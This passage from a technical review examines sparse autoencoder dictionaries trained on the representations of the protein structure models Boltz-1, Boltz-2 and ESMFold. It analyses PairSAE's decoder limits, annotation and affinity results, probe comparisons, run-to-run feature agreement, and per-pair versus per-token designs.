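2. Join mᵢ to the token's single-representation vector, sᵢ, which has 384 numbers, and normalise the result.
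3. Encode these 512 numbers as a sparse code, hᵢ, over 16,384 features.
4. Decode the codes into both representations:

ŝᵢ = Dₛ hᵢ + bₛ

ẑᵢⱼ = D_row hᵢ + D_col hⱼ + b_z

The D's are learned matrices and the b's are learned offsets. A reconstructed pair vector is therefore the sum of a term for token i, a term for token j and a constant. To save computation, each training step compares the pair vectors for only one partner j per token i.

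The summary in step 1 decomposes each complex separately, so the fifth pattern in one complex need not resemble the fifth in another. The signs are also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a pattern and its coordinates together changes nothing. The same entry of mᵢ can therefore mean different things in different complexes, which makes it hard to learn a shared dictionary.

The summary mᵢ is also small, with a squared length of at most 2, and its coordinates don't include the strength of each pattern. If the entries of the single representation sᵢ had a typical size of 1, its squared length would be 384, and the summary would make up at most about 0.5% of the combined squared length. The encoder could compensate with larger weights on the summary, but it may rely mostly on sᵢ.

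### What a row term plus a column term cannot represent

The decoder has a stricter limit. Write rᵢ for the row term of token i and cⱼ for the column term of token j. For any four tokens i, j, k and l, the offsets cancel and

ẑᵢⱼ + ẑₖₗ − ẑᵢₗ − ẑₖⱼ = (rᵢ + cⱼ) + (rₖ + cₗ) − (rᵢ + cₗ) − (rₖ + cⱼ) = 0

Suppose that residue i touches j and k touches l, but the cross pairs don't touch. A signal that is 1 for contacts and 0 for other pairs gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2, so the decoder cannot represent it. Its closest approximation is 0.5 for all four pairs, which doesn't distinguish contacts from non-contacts. This happens in almost every protein, for example when residue 10 faces residue 20 in one hairpin and residue 50 faces residue 60 in another.

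Distances have the same problem. If xᵢ is the position of residue i relative to the protein's centre, then

dᵢⱼ² = |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

The decoder can produce the first two terms, which depend only on each residue's distance from the centre, but not the dot product, which depends on where the residues are relative to each other. For points spread evenly through a ball, the first two terms account for only 2/9 of the variation in squared distance. Multidimensional scaling subtracts the row and column means of the squared distances before it recovers coordinates, which removes the kind of pattern this decoder can produce.

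Migliorini and colleagues don't report a reconstruction error for either representation, so it isn't clear how much of Boltz-2's pair representation PairSAE captures. The best possible reconstruction can be calculated without training a dictionary, because the row and column means give the closest sum of a row term and a column term. If that sum explained only a small share of the variance in the pair vectors, PairSAE would reconstruct them poorly however long it was trained.

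The codes could contain more information than the decoder can use. For example, the product of a feature in hᵢ and a feature in hⱼ might indicate a contact. But training favors only features that improve the reconstruction, so it would not favor these unless they also helped reconstruct the single representation. A decoder that multiplied the two tokens' features, as seq2pair multiplies projected residue vectors, would not have this constraint.

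### Annotations and affinity in Boltz-2

Migliorini and colleagues trained PairSAE on 40,000 protein–ligand complexes, with separate dictionaries for layers 33 and 64. They looked for the feature that best matched each annotation in UniProt, a protein database, and counted the annotations whose best match had an F1 of at least 0.5 on test complexes. A more lenient version of the score calculates recall over whole complexes instead of tokens.

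| | Token-level | Complex-level |
|---|---|---|
| PairSAE, layer 33 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, layer 64 | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| Neurons of ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.8% | 19.7% |

The token-level gap is enormous, but it is weak evidence about PairSAE's design because the baseline differs in both network and method. The baseline uses individual neurons (raw entries of the vectors) from the last layer of a smaller language model. PairSAE also has 16,384 features to choose from, compared with 1,280 neurons in that layer.

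The dictionaries that Parsan and colleagues trained on the larger ESM-2 are a fairer comparison. They had a matching feature for 49% of annotations, which is close to PairSAE's complex-level scores, although the annotations and scoring differ. A dictionary trained only on Boltz-2's single representation would be an even better baseline. Without that baseline, there is no evidence that the pair representation contributed to PairSAE's scores. Migliorini and colleagues illustrate three features, for transmembrane regions, disulfide bonds and protease active sites, and the annotations for all three label individual residues.

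The test complexes may also be too similar to those used to choose the features. Migliorini and colleagues selected the complexes at random, so the same protein could appear in both sets with different ligands. The active-site feature has an F1 of 0.93, but it may partly be detecting a well-studied protein family, since their example is HIV-1 protease.

They also used the features to predict how strongly a ligand binds. For each complex, they took each feature's highest value across all tokens and fitted a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. On new complexes, the model reached an R² of 0.528 with 291 features from layer 64 and 0.367 with 237 features from layer 33.

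The target was Boltz-2's own affinity prediction, not a laboratory measurement. The R² on the 980 training complexes was 0.816, so the model overfitted somewhat. It ranked the test complexes better than it predicted their exact values, with a rank correlation of 0.805. Ligand size would be a useful baseline, since larger molecules tend to bind more strongly and the ten most influential features at each layer are mostly active on ligands.

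One feature from layer 33 is active on complexes with low predicted affinity. In the examples shown, Boltz-2 had placed the ligand away from the protein, without stable contacts, so the feature may detect failed placements. A single token can summarise this relation between two molecules because recording that an atom has no partner doesn't require identifying one.

All of these results come from running Boltz-2 without alignments, to save computation. Its affinity predictions changed substantially when Migliorini and colleagues added alignments, so the features may differ in normal use.

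### Dictionaries for Boltz-1's single representation

Jedryszek and colleagues trained the Boltz-1 dictionaries for the same study as their probes and steering experiments. *Boltz-1 SAEs*, the documentation for one set, lists 75 dictionaries, three for each of 25 Pairformer layers. The three differ only in the random seed used in training. Each dictionary uses 256 of its 2,048 features to describe a vector of 384 numbers. They are less sparse than the ESMFold dictionaries, which use 16 features to describe 1,024 numbers.

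Before training, evolve-away subtracted the average vector. It reports that ten of the dimensions hold about 98% of the squared size of the raw vectors, but only about 29% after the subtraction, so most of this concentration came from a constant offset shared by all residues. Without the subtraction, the squared-error loss would have led the dictionary to use its capacity on those ten dimensions.

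Jedryszek and colleagues found that probes trained on labels identify secondary structure better than single features do. At the end of the trunk, the probe for helices had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best feature. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. The probes did better even though the comparison favours the features, because the researchers chose the best of 2,048 features on the same data they used for scoring but tested the probes on new proteins.

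The dictionary keeps nearly all of this information, since a probe that used all the features together recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1. Secondary structure is therefore spread over many features. Across the concepts tested, the best single feature beat the best raw neuron by about 0.03 on average. This small gap makes it less likely that PairSAE's large lead over ESM-2's neurons comes mainly from using a dictionary, although PairSAE has eight times as many features.

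Probes also gave better directions for steering. Adding the best helix feature raised the share of helical residues by 0.029, compared with 0.039 for the probe's direction. Adding the best coil feature raised the share of coil residues by only 0.001, compared with 0.061 for the probe's direction. Single features are therefore most useful for properties that nobody has labelled yet.

### Agreement between training runs

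If a dictionary recovers the units that a network uses, training it again with a different seed should produce roughly the same features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to improve this agreement by penalising large weights. The Boltz-1 dictionaries use the same penalty. In a small language model, the penalty raised the share of surviving features that recurred in all three runs from under 2% to about 35%. But it also eliminated most features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. The number of recurring features therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

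For Boltz-1, agreement between runs depends strongly on the type of feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) takes the best feature for each property at each of 21 layers and checks whether the other two runs contain a close match. They did for 56% of the features for amino-acid types, but only 16% for secondary structure and 15% for functional annotations.

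A feature that doesn't recur across runs can still correspond to real biology. At layer 20, four features picked out residues that bind zinc, with 6 to 13 times as many zinc-binding sites as expected among histidines and cysteines. Another was active on nine of the 23 occurrences of His-Arg-Asp, a catalytic motif in kinases, and on no other histidine in proteins with that motif. All five matched poorly across runs, with average cosine similarities of 0.21 to 0.41. A single run therefore finds only some of the features a dictionary could learn.

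Jedryszek and Crook also used a language model to test 141 of the rarer features at this layer. They showed the model four stretches of sequence where a feature was active and a fifth chosen for a different feature, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For 17 features, it was right at least half the time, where chance is 20%. However, a simple rule based only on the highlighted amino acids was right slightly more often overall than the model (36% compared with 34%). The test therefore mostly finds features for amino-acid type and is weak evidence about structure.

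Other dictionaries from 2026 cover the diffusion modules, including evolve-away's for Boltz-1 and those for AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 in *bish-bash-fold* (Kim, Vonessen and Finn, 2026).

### One code per pair or one per token

| | ESMFold pair dictionaries | PairSAE | Boltz-1 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for each | Ordered pair of residues | Token | Residue |
| Input | Pair vector | Single vector and pair summary | Single vector |
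| Reconstructs | Pair vector | Single and pair vectors | Single vector |
| Training data | 967 proteins | 40,000 complexes | 84,074 proteins |

A per-token code is the natural choice for properties such as amino-acid type, burial or zinc binding, because it needs to record each property only once per residue. In a protein of 100 residues, 199 pair vectors involve any given residue, so a per-pair dictionary may repeat the residue's charge in all of them.

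A per-pair dictionary is better suited than a per-token one to representing relations between residues. If each token's code records only whether the residue has a partner, the four codes are the same for a structure in which i pairs with j and k with l as for one in which i pairs with l and k with j. A per-pair dictionary can distinguish these structures because its features are active on particular pairs. The ESMFold dictionaries contain features for paired strands and helix contacts.

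Dictionaries trained only on Boltz-1's single representation are likely to miss much of the geometry between residues, which *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* finds mainly in the pair representation.

A per-pair dictionary can be trained on a sample of pairs, so the quadratic growth in the number of pairs with protein length is less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues took about 5,000 pairs from each protein. Taking 120 pairs from each of 40,000 proteins would give the same number of vectors and far more variety. After training, a researcher could compute codes only for the pairs of interest.

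A per-pair dictionary for Boltz-1's Pairformer would be particularly useful for studying triangle updates. Researchers could remove a feature from one pair and measure how other pairs change. In the Pairformer, this would isolate the effect of triangle updates. The same test is harder to interpret in ESMFold, where pairs can also affect each other through the single representation.
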